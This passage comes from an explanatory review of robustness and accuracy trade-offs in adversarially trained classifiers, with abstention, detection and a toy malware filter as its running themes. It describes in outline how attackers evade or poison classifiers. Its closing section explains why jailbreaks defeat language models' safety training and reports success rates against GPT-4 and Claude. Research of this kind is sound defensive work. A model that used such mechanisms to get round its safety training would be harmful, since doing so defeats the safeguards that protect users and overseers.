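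| Data set | Closest test and training images | Closest pair of training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy training images. Every distance is more than twice the budget. The MNIST distance of 0.737 is too small for the budget of 0.4 that Tramèr and colleagues tested, because it is less than twice that budget.

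If every possible input of one class is at least 2ε from every possible input of any other, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who can move an input by at most ε leaves it within ε of its own class and at least ε from any other, so its own class is still at least as close. This classifier resembles the nearest-neighbour rule, but it measures the distance to every possible input of a class, while a real classifier has only a finite sample.

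Yang and colleagues recognise that distances within a finite sample don't establish the distances between whole classes, but they consider close pairs rare enough to ignore because none appeared in the test sets. The distances are weak evidence, though, because two images with thousands of pixel values nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. Data from the task by Tsipras and colleagues, in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict, would pass the same test. Among 50,000 files with 10,000 weak features each, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, about 70 times the most the attacker can change any feature.

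The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also showed that real images contain predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse within the usual budget, even though the images themselves are far apart. A robust classifier can't rely on these patterns, and the distances between images don't show whether the remaining patterns are enough for the same accuracy.

Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not be able to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple linear rule is perfectly accurate. The sign of one feature gives the class. The remaining features also determine the class, through an arbitrary rule that assigns a class to each corner of a hypercube. If the attacker can reverse the sign, a robust classifier has to use the arbitrary rule. With 100 features,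 the hypercube has 2⁹⁹ corners, so the training examples will cover almost none of them.

Yang and colleagues also blame training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images but only 44% on test images. It was therefore flexible enough to be robust around the images it had trained on, but this robustness did not carry over to new ones. They tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to improve generalisation. With TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. Since both measures improved, the networks trained without dropout had not reached any unavoidable trade-off.

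### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* that, if a classifier can take any shape, the distance between the Bayes-optimal boundary and the boundary that minimises robust error is at most of order √ε. If the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, the distance is at most of order ε.

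A rough calculation shows why the boundary moves further at a corner than on a smooth curve. Cases within ε of the boundary count towards robust error, so shortening the boundary by a length t reduces that error by about εt. Near a corner, cutting across at a distance t shortens the boundary by about t. The cut misclassifies an area of about t², but the classes are almost equally likely there, so it adds only about t³ to the ordinary error. The two effects balance when t is about √ε. On a smooth curve, moving a unit length of boundary by t adds about t² to the ordinary error and reduces robust error by about εt, so they balance when t is about ε. With ε = 0.01, the boundary might move by 0.1 at a corner and 0.01 elsewhere, ignoring constants.

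"Accuracy" in this theorem refers to the accuracy of the boundary's position, not the share of correct answers. On a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy should be even smaller, about ε², because the affected strip is about ε wide and the two labels are almost equally likely within it.

Morris and colleagues say the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues is about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier, so flexibility alone can't resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Their own bound includes a constant that depends on the data, and it is informative only when the budget is small enough. In the malware example, averaging the weak features still gives 97.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.01. The trade-off becomes severe when the budget is large enough to reverse those features.

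The table compares the assumptions behind these theorems.

| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The reliable feature is sometimes wrong, and the attacker can reverse the others | Very high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, stripes | Opposite classes lie within the budget of each other | The most accurate classifier has no robust accuracy |
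| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | A smooth generator produces all the images | Most images are close to one that gets a different answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Classes are at least twice the budget apart | A perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists |
| Morris and colleagues | Classes overlap, and the likelier class changes steadily across the boundary | For small budgets, the robust boundary stays near the Bayes-optimal one |

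The theorems are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is about which assumptions fit real data. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but with ten features and a budget of 0.1, it requires more than 10¹⁵ examples, ignoring constants.

### Robustness takes more examples

Sometimes a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but robustness requires more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The points in each class are normally distributed. One example is enough for high clean accuracy, however many features there are. For high robust accuracy, the number of examples has to grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d, whatever the learning method, where d is the number of features and ε is the most an attacker can change each one.

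Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with an average of +1 in malicious files and −1 in benign ones and a standard deviation of 5. The classifier reverses the signs of its benign training examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights. With a single example, the weights are mostly noise, but the noise nearly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 weighted features, so clean accuracy is about 99.99%. An attacker can choose each change according to the sign of the corresponding weight, so that the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, robust accuracy is close to zero.

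Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights, which raises robust accuracy in this task to about 29% with four examples and 99.5% with ten. The classifier doesn't have to give up accuracy to become robust here, but a designer who looked only at clean accuracy would stop collecting data after the first example.

### Unlabelled and synthetic examples

Some of the extra examples don't need human labels. The TRADES penalty for changing an answer never uses the correct label, so unlabelled inputs can also be used to train the network to keep its answers constant. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had an ordinary classifier label 500,000 additional photographs, then trained a robust network on those and the original 50,000. On RobustBench's 2020 list, their network has 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy, about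 five and six points higher, respectively, than the earlier TRADES network.

More recent defences use synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million different synthetic images and the original photographs. It reached 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 71.7% robust accuracy.

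The generative models had learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, so the synthetic images probably help by filling in gaps between the originals. When Bartoldson and colleagues used generators whose images resembled real ones less, extra images helped less and the achievable robustness was lower.

### When more training hurts

Adversarial training can increase clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this on small training sets, especially with MNIST, where small changes to an image rarely change which digit it shows. As they added examples, ordinary training caught up with adversarial training and then overtook it. With enough data, an ordinary network can learn the fragile features that adversarial training makes a network ignore.

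*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that more training data can reduce a robust model's clean accuracy in some simple tasks. One example is a linear classifier that keeps a feature only if its average in the training data is larger than the attacker's budget. In a small training set, chance pushes the averages of some weak but useful features above that threshold, usually with the right sign. In a large training set, the averages settle near their true values, which are below the threshold, so the classifier drops all of these features.

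Adding training examples can reduce accuracy even when the examples are correct and noise-free. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) by fitting a smooth curve, called a spline, to a few points on a staircase. An ordinary fit is almost a straight line and stays close to the staircase throughout. Robust training adds slightly shifted copies of each point at the same height, because small shifts along a step don't change the height. The curve now has to be flat at every training point, and the smoothest such curve is far from the staircase where there are no examples.

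A calculation with two features shows how a correct training example can increase a learner's error. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and the learner predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The features are independent, with means of zero and variances of 1 and 9. If several pairs of weights fit the training data, the learner uses the smallest. With no relevant examples, it sets both weights to zero, and its average squared error is 1. After one correct example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1, the smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½, and the error rises to ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 9 = 2.5. The error rises because the learner now relies on x₂, which varies widely and is unrelated to y.

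Unlabelled data can fix this. In robust self-training, the learner must fit all the labelled examples but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model's predictions on unlabelled inputs. Because x₂ varies widely across these inputs, the learner gives it little weight. The weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the error falls to 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this method removes the trade-off in noise-free linear regression. Real image classifiers are neither linear nor noise-free, but the self-trained network on RobustBench also improved on both measures.

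### The law of robustness

The size of a model can also limit its robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy training data closely while its output changes only gradually. With n examples, d features and p parameters, the steepest slope of the output must be at least about √(nd/p). If there are about as many parameters as examples, the steepest slope is at least about √d. Keeping the slope gentle requires about nd parameters, d times the number of examples.

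The proof assumes a property called isoperimetry, which holds for normally distributed data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. Under this assumption, if the inputs have many dimensions d, a function with a gentle slope has nearly the same value at almost all of them. Any one such function is therefore very unlikely to match the random noise in n labels. If its slope is at most L, the probability is about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p distinct functions, so one of them can match the noise only if p is at least about nd/L².

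A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful slope. The slope of its underlying score doesn't work either, because multiplying every score by ten makes the slope ten times steeper without changing any answers. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extend the law to classifiers by using the average robustness radius instead. They prove that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error any model of its kind can achieve, its average radius is at most of order √(p/(nd)). This assumes at least as many parameters as examples and a large number of features.

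CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. Von Berg and colleagues note that if the data lie on a manifold, the relevant dimension is the manifold's. With 20 dimensions, roughly what Salvatore and colleagues estimated for a single class, nd is only a million. The one-nearest-neighbour rule stores exactly nd numbers, since it keeps every feature of every example.

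Von Berg and colleagues also found that wider networks had larger average radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the law gives only a minimum size. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with tens of millions of parameters still have no robust accuracy, because extra parameters make a smoother fit possible but don't ensure that training finds it. The law also applies only to models that have fitted noise in their labels, so it has little bearing on tasks in which the labels are certain.

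### How large is the trade-off now?

The table shows the progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255 per value.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Most robust in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
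| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench. The most robust ImageNet model uses the same method and has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy, at a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255.

Since 2019, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together, so much of the early loss of accuracy was avoidable. The latest robust networks are almost as accurate as the ordinary network in the first row, but the best ordinary classifiers are more accurate than that network, reaching 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for an ordinary model of the same design, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

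The gap was 14 points on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes instead of 10, so each class has a tenth as many examples. This fits the finding that robustness needs more data, although having more classes also makes the task harder in other ways.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger models and more data could close the gap. They trained hundreds of networks and fitted the loss with a formula,

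L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the loss falls towards E, which no amount of scaling removes. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, they predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. They conclude that progress will have to come from better methods.

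Later results fit this forecast but hardly test it. MeanSparse adds only 1.6 points to Bartoldson and colleagues' best result. It modifies a network of the same design after training, so the gain comes from a better method rather than scale. MeanSparse still topped the leaderboard when Bunzel published his comparison in July 2026, but the newest model listed dated from 2024. The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained.

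They found a possible reason for the plateau when they examined the 2,629 altered test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify each one. By the researchers' criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people classified all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. These figures are rough because three judges from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample.

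This also complicates the argument from the distances between classes. Yang and colleagues may be right that a classifier could keep each image's original label under any change of up to 8/255, but some of those labels would no longer match what people see, as with the altered MNIST digits.

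## Can a classifier recognise thin evidence and decline to decide?

The toy malware filter from the first section labels a file at 9 benign with over 99.99% confidence, though the votes have a total weight of only 0.0003. A simple repair is to make the filter abstain unless the total weight is at least 0.1. It still classifies a file at 1.3, where the total is 3.90, but abstains on one at 9. Overall, it classifies every file from about −1.5 to 7.1 and abstains on the rest.

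The filter now also rejects every harmless new file with a total of 9, such as a program in an obscure language. The low total shows that no training file is nearby, but not whether the new file is an attack.

Two kinds of attack still work. A malware author can move his file from 1.3 to 3.6, just past the decision boundary, where the verdict is benign and the total weight of 0.69 is comfortably above the threshold. He can also plant a training file at 9, which adds a weight of 1 there, so the filter no longer abstains. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would stop a single planted file, but with the original training set the filter would then never label anything benign. That set has only one benign file, which contributes a weight of at most 1, and the malicious files add less than 0.5 wherever the benign file outweighs them.

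### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs in a region where the label is uncertain, from novelty rejection, for inputs in a region with little or no training data. In the toy filter, a file at 9 is novel, while a file at 3.55 is ambiguous because the votes there have a reasonable total weight but split evenly.

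A test that catches files near the decision boundary can miss files far from the training data. Linear classifiers commonly abstain within a set distance of the boundary, according to *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026). A classifier using that rule would abstain on the file at 3.55, which is on the boundary. It would still classify the file at 9, which is 5.45 from the boundary, more than twice as far as any training file.

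*Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) credits C. K. Chow with formalising the trade-off between errors and refusals. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal a penalty of c, refusing has the lower expected penalty whenever the likelier class has a probability below 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when that probability is at least 90%. This works if the probabilities are right, but at 9 the toy filter gives one class a probability above 99.99%, so it would answer. The same review covers newer methods that set a threshold on a network's confidence, average several networks, or reject inputs whose predicted label keeps changing during training. All of these methods rely on the models' outputs and don't measure how many training examples are near the input.

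### Counting the refusals

A classifier's abstention rate is the share of cases it leaves unclassified. *AbstainGNN* (2026) defines coverage as the proportion of cases on which the model makes a prediction, so the two add up to 100%. The error on accepted cases is the share of those predictions that are wrong. If a filter classifies 900 of 1,000 files and gets 9 wrong, its abstention rate is 10% and its error on accepted cases is 1%.

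A classifier's error rate and its coverage, the share of cases it answers, can each mislead without the other, since a filter that answers only on the easiest file in a thousand may never make a mistake. Designers therefore either assign a penalty to each refusal, as Chow did, or fix the coverage and minimise errors on the cases answered.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) counts abstentions explicitly when it reports certified robustness, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. In its tests of actual attacks, the classifier always has to answer, since an attack could otherwise fail merely because the classifier abstained.

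### An attacker with unlimited reach

A classifier that declines to decide when an input is too far from its known examples can withstand some attackers that defeat every classifier that must answer. A tiny change to an input can move its learned features a long way, so *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can move the features any distance without changing the true class. The attacker can only move them within a random low-dimensional subspace, such as a line in a random direction through the original point.

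A classifier that always answers can be exploited because it has to divide all of feature space among its classes. In a ball so large that nearly all natural cases lie close to its centre, at least one class occupies no more than half of the volume. For an example of that class, a random point in the ball gets a different label at least about half the time. A random point can be chosen by picking a random direction from the example and then a distance, so at least about half of all directions lead to an error somewhere. Moving the boundary to give this class more space leaves less for another. The argument holds however far apart the classes are.

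The random direction matters. Suppose there are three features, with all malicious files at (1, 1, 1) and all benign ones at (−1, −1, −1). A majority vote of the three signs withstands an attacker who can change only one feature, by any amount, but not one who can move any distance along a random line, because that changes all three features at once.

Balcan and colleagues' defence is the one-nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off τ. If the closest training example is further away than τ, the rule abstains. Most of the space then produces no verdict at all, so the attacker's line has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, the chance of this is at most

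m(τ/r)^(n−1)

where m is the number of training examples and n is the number of feature dimensions. Suppose m is 50,000 and τ is half of r. With 10 dimensions the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. With 20 it is 9.5%, and with 50 it is less than one in ten billion. If the attacker controls k dimensions instead of one, the exponent falls to n − k and r effectively shrinks, so he must control only a small part of the space. An attacker who can move in every direction beats any defence by landing on an example from another class.

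The rule also has to answer most natural cases. Suppose these fall into N groups, each no wider than τ and each containing at least a share β of all cases. Then (1/β) ln(N/γ) training examples are enough to include at least one from every group with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 1%, that is about 11,500 examples for 1,000 groups of equal size, and about 690,000 for 10,000 groups that each account for one case in 50,000.

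Balcan and colleagues also give a bound on the number of examples needed, based on how many dimensions the natural cases vary in. If the data spread over a region ten times as wide as the cut-off, about 5,000 examples are enough in two dimensions, but five dimensions require over 70 million. The rule therefore works best when the feature space has many dimensions but natural cases vary in only a few of them.

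In experiments on features from contrastive learning, the abstention rule had high robust accuracy and low abstention rates, and clearly beat classifiers that could not abstain. The attacker was again restricted to random subspaces of the feature space. A real attacker changes pixels or bytes and can search for changes that move the features in a direction that helps the attack, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the rule would work against one.

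### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any inputs. They argue that the learner must be able to abstain, because the training data may not determine the class of a distant input. The learner also needs access to the whole batch of unlabelled inputs before it decides which ones to answer, because an attacker who finds one error can submit it thousands of times, and each copy may look normal by itself.

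The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows the classifier and the algorithm, then takes n new natural cases and replaces any number of them. Rejectron looks for another rule of the same type that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the submitted inputs as possible, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a share ε of the batch.

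This limits errors because the true rule is one of the possible rivals, assuming it belongs to the same family. If the classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would give different answers on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also limits refusals of natural cases, because it never abstains on a training example, and new natural cases come from the same source.

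With high probability, both the share of the batch that Rejectron gets wrong and the share of natural cases it refuses are at most about

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible combination. For linear rules with ten features, d is 11. The limit is then 18% with 10,000 training examples and 2.1% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, no algorithm can do much better. The limit gets worse if the true rule lies outside the family. If the best available rule is wrong on 2% of cases, no algorithm can guarantee that both shares will be below 5%.

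An error rate of 2.1% still means 21,000 errors in a million inputs, and a malware author may need only one. The algorithm can also decline to classify much of a batch if an attacker has altered much of it.

Rejectron doesn't measure training density, so it can accept the toy file at 9. Suppose the family consists of rules that label a file malicious if its feature lies within a single interval. Any such rule that fits the training files must include 1.0 to 1.6 and stop before 5.0, so they all label 9 benign. That label depends on the assumption that malicious files form one interval. The rules disagree at −3, so a batch full of files there would make Rejectron abstain.

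Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm on handwritten lower-case letters. It trained a second classifier to distinguish submitted inputs from training inputs, and refused to classify the most distinctive submitted inputs. In one test, an attacker took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each, with one pixel slightly changed in every copy. In the other, the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use the batch of submitted inputs to decide, had an error rate of 77% in the first test and 0.8% in the second. The simplified algorithm made few errors and refused few natural letters in both tests, although the attack was unusually easy to detect because it repeated eight images thousands of times.

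### Checking the neighbours at every layer

A batch of inputs isn't always available, so other methods judge each input separately. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare an input with the training examples at every layer of a neural network. They reason that an adversarial example starts out resembling its true class, so some layer must move it towards the wrong one. The neighbours' labels should then change between the early and late layers.

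At each layer, the method finds the 75 training examples whose features are most similar to the input's. For each possible class, it counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a different label. It then compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out examples with known labels. If the count for a class is 60 and only 2% of the held-out examples have counts of 60 or more, that class scores 2%. The method predicts the highest-scoring class and reports its score as the prediction's credibility. A designer can make the classifier abstain when credibility is low.

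The method was about as accurate as the underlying network on digits, house numbers and traffic signs. On inputs from unfamiliar classes and on geometrically transformed images, the method's average credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was between 20% and 50%. However, credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not their distance, so an input far from all the training data still gets a high score if its 75 nearest neighbours at each layer happen to agree.

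*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) presents a stronger attack on this method. Gradient descent can't work directly on a list of neighbours, because the list changes in jumps. The attack instead pulls the image's features towards selected training examples of another class and pushes them away from examples of the true class. It updates the selection as the image changes. The attack fooled the method on all 100 test digits.

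| Classifier (MNIST) | Average change needed for an error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.40 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 1.75 |
| Adversarially trained network | 2.83 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours, error with credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours, error with credibility of 1 | 4.03 |

The method is less robust than an adversarially trained network if it has to answer every time. The last two rows are more encouraging, because an attacker who also wants high credibility has to visibly change the digit so that it resembles the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner warn that a better attack might need smaller changes. Requiring a credibility of 0.275 could also mean refusing up to about 27% of ordinary digits, because credibility is a rank among held-out examples.

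### Is detection easier than classification?

Detecting that someone has altered an image can be hard, even though it seems easier than working out what the image originally showed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker did not know about the defence. They concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

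A detector here is a classifier that may also abstain. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original input correctly and either classifies correctly or rejects every altered version within ε. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2.

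The classifier runs the detector on the altered input and returns any label it gives. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. The search must succeed, because the detector accepts the original input, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. The input it finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, and so within ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct.

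This search would take far too long to run on a real network, but it needs no extra training data. Since a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, Tramèr argues that a detector with implausibly good results has probably not faced a strong enough attack. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% for changes of length up to 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best existing one had 30%. Most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection.

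Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. Abstaining can therefore roughly double the perturbation budget that a classifier withstands. Certified defences fit this pattern well. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven robust accuracy of 39% at a budget of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

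Limits on robust classifiers therefore also apply to detectors at twice the budget. In the malware example based on Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, a filter with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.06. A filter that can abstain has the same limit at a budget of 0.12.

Balcan and colleagues' finding that abstaining helps far more doesn't contradict this, because their attacker can move any distance, but only along random directions. Tramèr's construction works only if every possible change lies within a fixed distance, so that a search around the altered input finds the original. It also doesn't cover attacks such as a sticker placed over part of an image, whose size is not a distance in the required sense.

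*Learning to Verify* (2026) argues that detectors must recognise attacks they did not see in training, and favours combining several aspects of a model's behaviour over using a single confidence score. Tramèr's test applies to these detectors too, as long as their designers claim they are robust within a fixed distance.

### What abstaining costs on ordinary inputs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti prove in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) that making a classifier more robust by having it abstain always worsens its performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses the region to abstain on. They keep the decision boundary fixed and enlarge that region. They count a refusal as an error on an unaltered input, but not on one an attacker has altered.

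The result follows almost directly from these definitions. A refusal counts as an error, just as a wrong label does, so refusing an unaltered input adds an error if the classifier would have labelled it correctly and saves nothing if it would have labelled it wrongly. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that the classifier doesn't mislabel any more inputs than before, which makes this trade-off milder than the one in adversarial training.

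The accuracy lost by abstaining depends on how many natural cases fall in the added region. Suppose the toy filter abstains within 0.6 of its boundary, from 2.95 to 4.15. None of its five test files lies in this gap. An attacker with a budget of 2 could previously flip two of the five, but now any file he moves across the boundary lands in the gap, and the filter abstains. Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, and the filter still classifies all five original files. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that some natural cases fall in the gap.

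Designers can also let the boundary change by training the network to abstain. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained networks with an extra "abstain" output. The training objective rewarded the correct class on unaltered images, and either the correct class or "abstain" on altered ones. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks made fewer errors on both unaltered and altered images than adversarially trained networks that abstained near their boundaries. They also usually abstained on pure noise, which a rule based only on distance from the boundary may fail to do.

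### Who gets turned away?

An average abstention rate can hide how unevenly the abstentions fall. The 10,000 rare groups from the section on poisoning together make up a fifth of all cases. With 50,000 training examples, about 37% of these groups have no example. A classifier that abstains on exactly the groups with no example abstains on 7% of all cases, but on 37% of rare cases and no common ones. If it requires two examples per group, to protect against a single planted one, it abstains on 74% of rare cases and about 15% of all cases.

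For people in a rare group, a refusal may be better than a wrong answer. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a refusal can also withhold an answer that would have been correct, or single out people who would rather stay anonymous. They add that the option to abstain gives designers an excuse not to collect representative data. For example, software that infers gender from photographs is much less accurate on dark-skinned faces, and they recommend collecting more diverse data in that case or not using machine learning at all.

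Most of the cases a classifier declines to decide may be harmless. Suppose a filter receives a million harmless files a day and declines to classify 1% of them, while attackers send 100 unfamiliar malicious files and it declines to classify any of those. Of the 10,100 unclassified files, 99% are harmless. If the system blocks them all, it blocks harmless programs that are merely unusual. If it lets them all through, it also admits the malicious files. If a person checks them, everyone in the queue waits, and an attacker can lengthen the queue by submitting strange files.

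Checking produces new training data. Once a reviewer has labelled a harmless program with a feature value of 9 and added it to the toy filter's training set, the filter will classify files with values up to about 11.1, so the next harmless program in that range won't have to wait for review. But an attacker can exploit this without planting a false label. He can submit a harmless program at 9, wait for the reviewer to approve it, and then send malware with the same feature value.

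## Do language models' refusals show the same pattern?

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude has to answer or refuse each request. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast and varied collection. Developers then give it safety training on far fewer examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless ones with helpful answers. Few later requests match these examples exactly, so the model has to generalise, as a malware filter does.

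A language model usually refuses when a request resembles ones it learned to refuse, whereas a model that abstains does so because it lacks evidence. If a request resembles none of the requests it learned to refuse, the language model tends to answer, like the toy filter with a closed boundary around the malicious files.

### Mismatched generalisation

A jailbreak is an altered request that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. One, competing objectives, has little to do with sparse data. The model has also learned to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and an attacker can set these objectives against its training to refuse.

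The other reason is mismatched generalisation, which occurs when an input is outside the scope of safety training but within that of pretraining. Pretraining covers many more forms of input than safety training does, so the model can understand and carry out some requests in forms where it has seen hardly any examples of refusal.

Unlike the toy filter at 9, a language model can have plenty of pretraining data similar to a request but almost no safety examples like it, so its answer may be both competent and harmful.

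Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then leading models. Attacks based on the two principles succeeded on all 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests. Developers had used such requests to improve the models' safety, so the models were familiar with the subjects even when an attack presented them in an unfamiliar form. Wei and colleagues warned that unless safety training broadens too, the mismatch could get worse in larger models, which pick up more abilities in pretraining.

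### How uneven is the protection?

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models. Most of the tests divide their questions into categories, and the jailbreak categories are types of attack. For each model and test, the researchers subtracted the worst category's score from the best category's. The average gap was 47.0 points for jailbreaks, so a typical model that resisted 90% of attacks of one type might resist only 43% of another.

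In a test unrelated to refusals, models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative after it had been rewritten in an unfamiliar style, such as Shakespearean or biblical. The average gap was only 13.6 points, which shows that the ability to understand a text carries over fairly evenly to new styles.

This contrast fits mismatched generalisation, but the two tests differ in other ways. The restyled texts, unlike the attacks, were not designed to defeat the models. Guessing between positive and negative also gets about half the answers right, whereas resistance to an attack can fall to zero. Harmful requests without a jailbreak make a fairer comparison, since the model is still deciding whether to refuse. On those requests, the average gap between categories was 16.8 points, which suggests that refusals generalise much better across harmful subjects than across types of attack.

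Deniz and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones. Models vary widely around the average, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 96% on each of the three jailbreak tests, so wide gaps are not inevitable, at least on published attacks.

### Does training against one attack protect against others?

Developers rarely publish their safety data, so outsiders can't tell which attacks a commercial model has trained on, but researchers who train their own models know which attacks they used. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for models made of many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The method finds the experts that successful jailbreaks activate unusually often, trains those experts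 to refuse, and then trains the router to treat jailbreaks like the plain versions of the same requests.

They trained one such model, OLMoE, on three types of attack, separately and together. The table shows how often it then gave a harmless response to harmful requests that were not in its training data.

| Attacks in training | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 20% |
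| A only | 100% | 30% | 18% |
| B only | 44% | 99% | 22% |
| C only | 55% | 54% | 96% |
| A, B and C | 99% | 97% | 87% |

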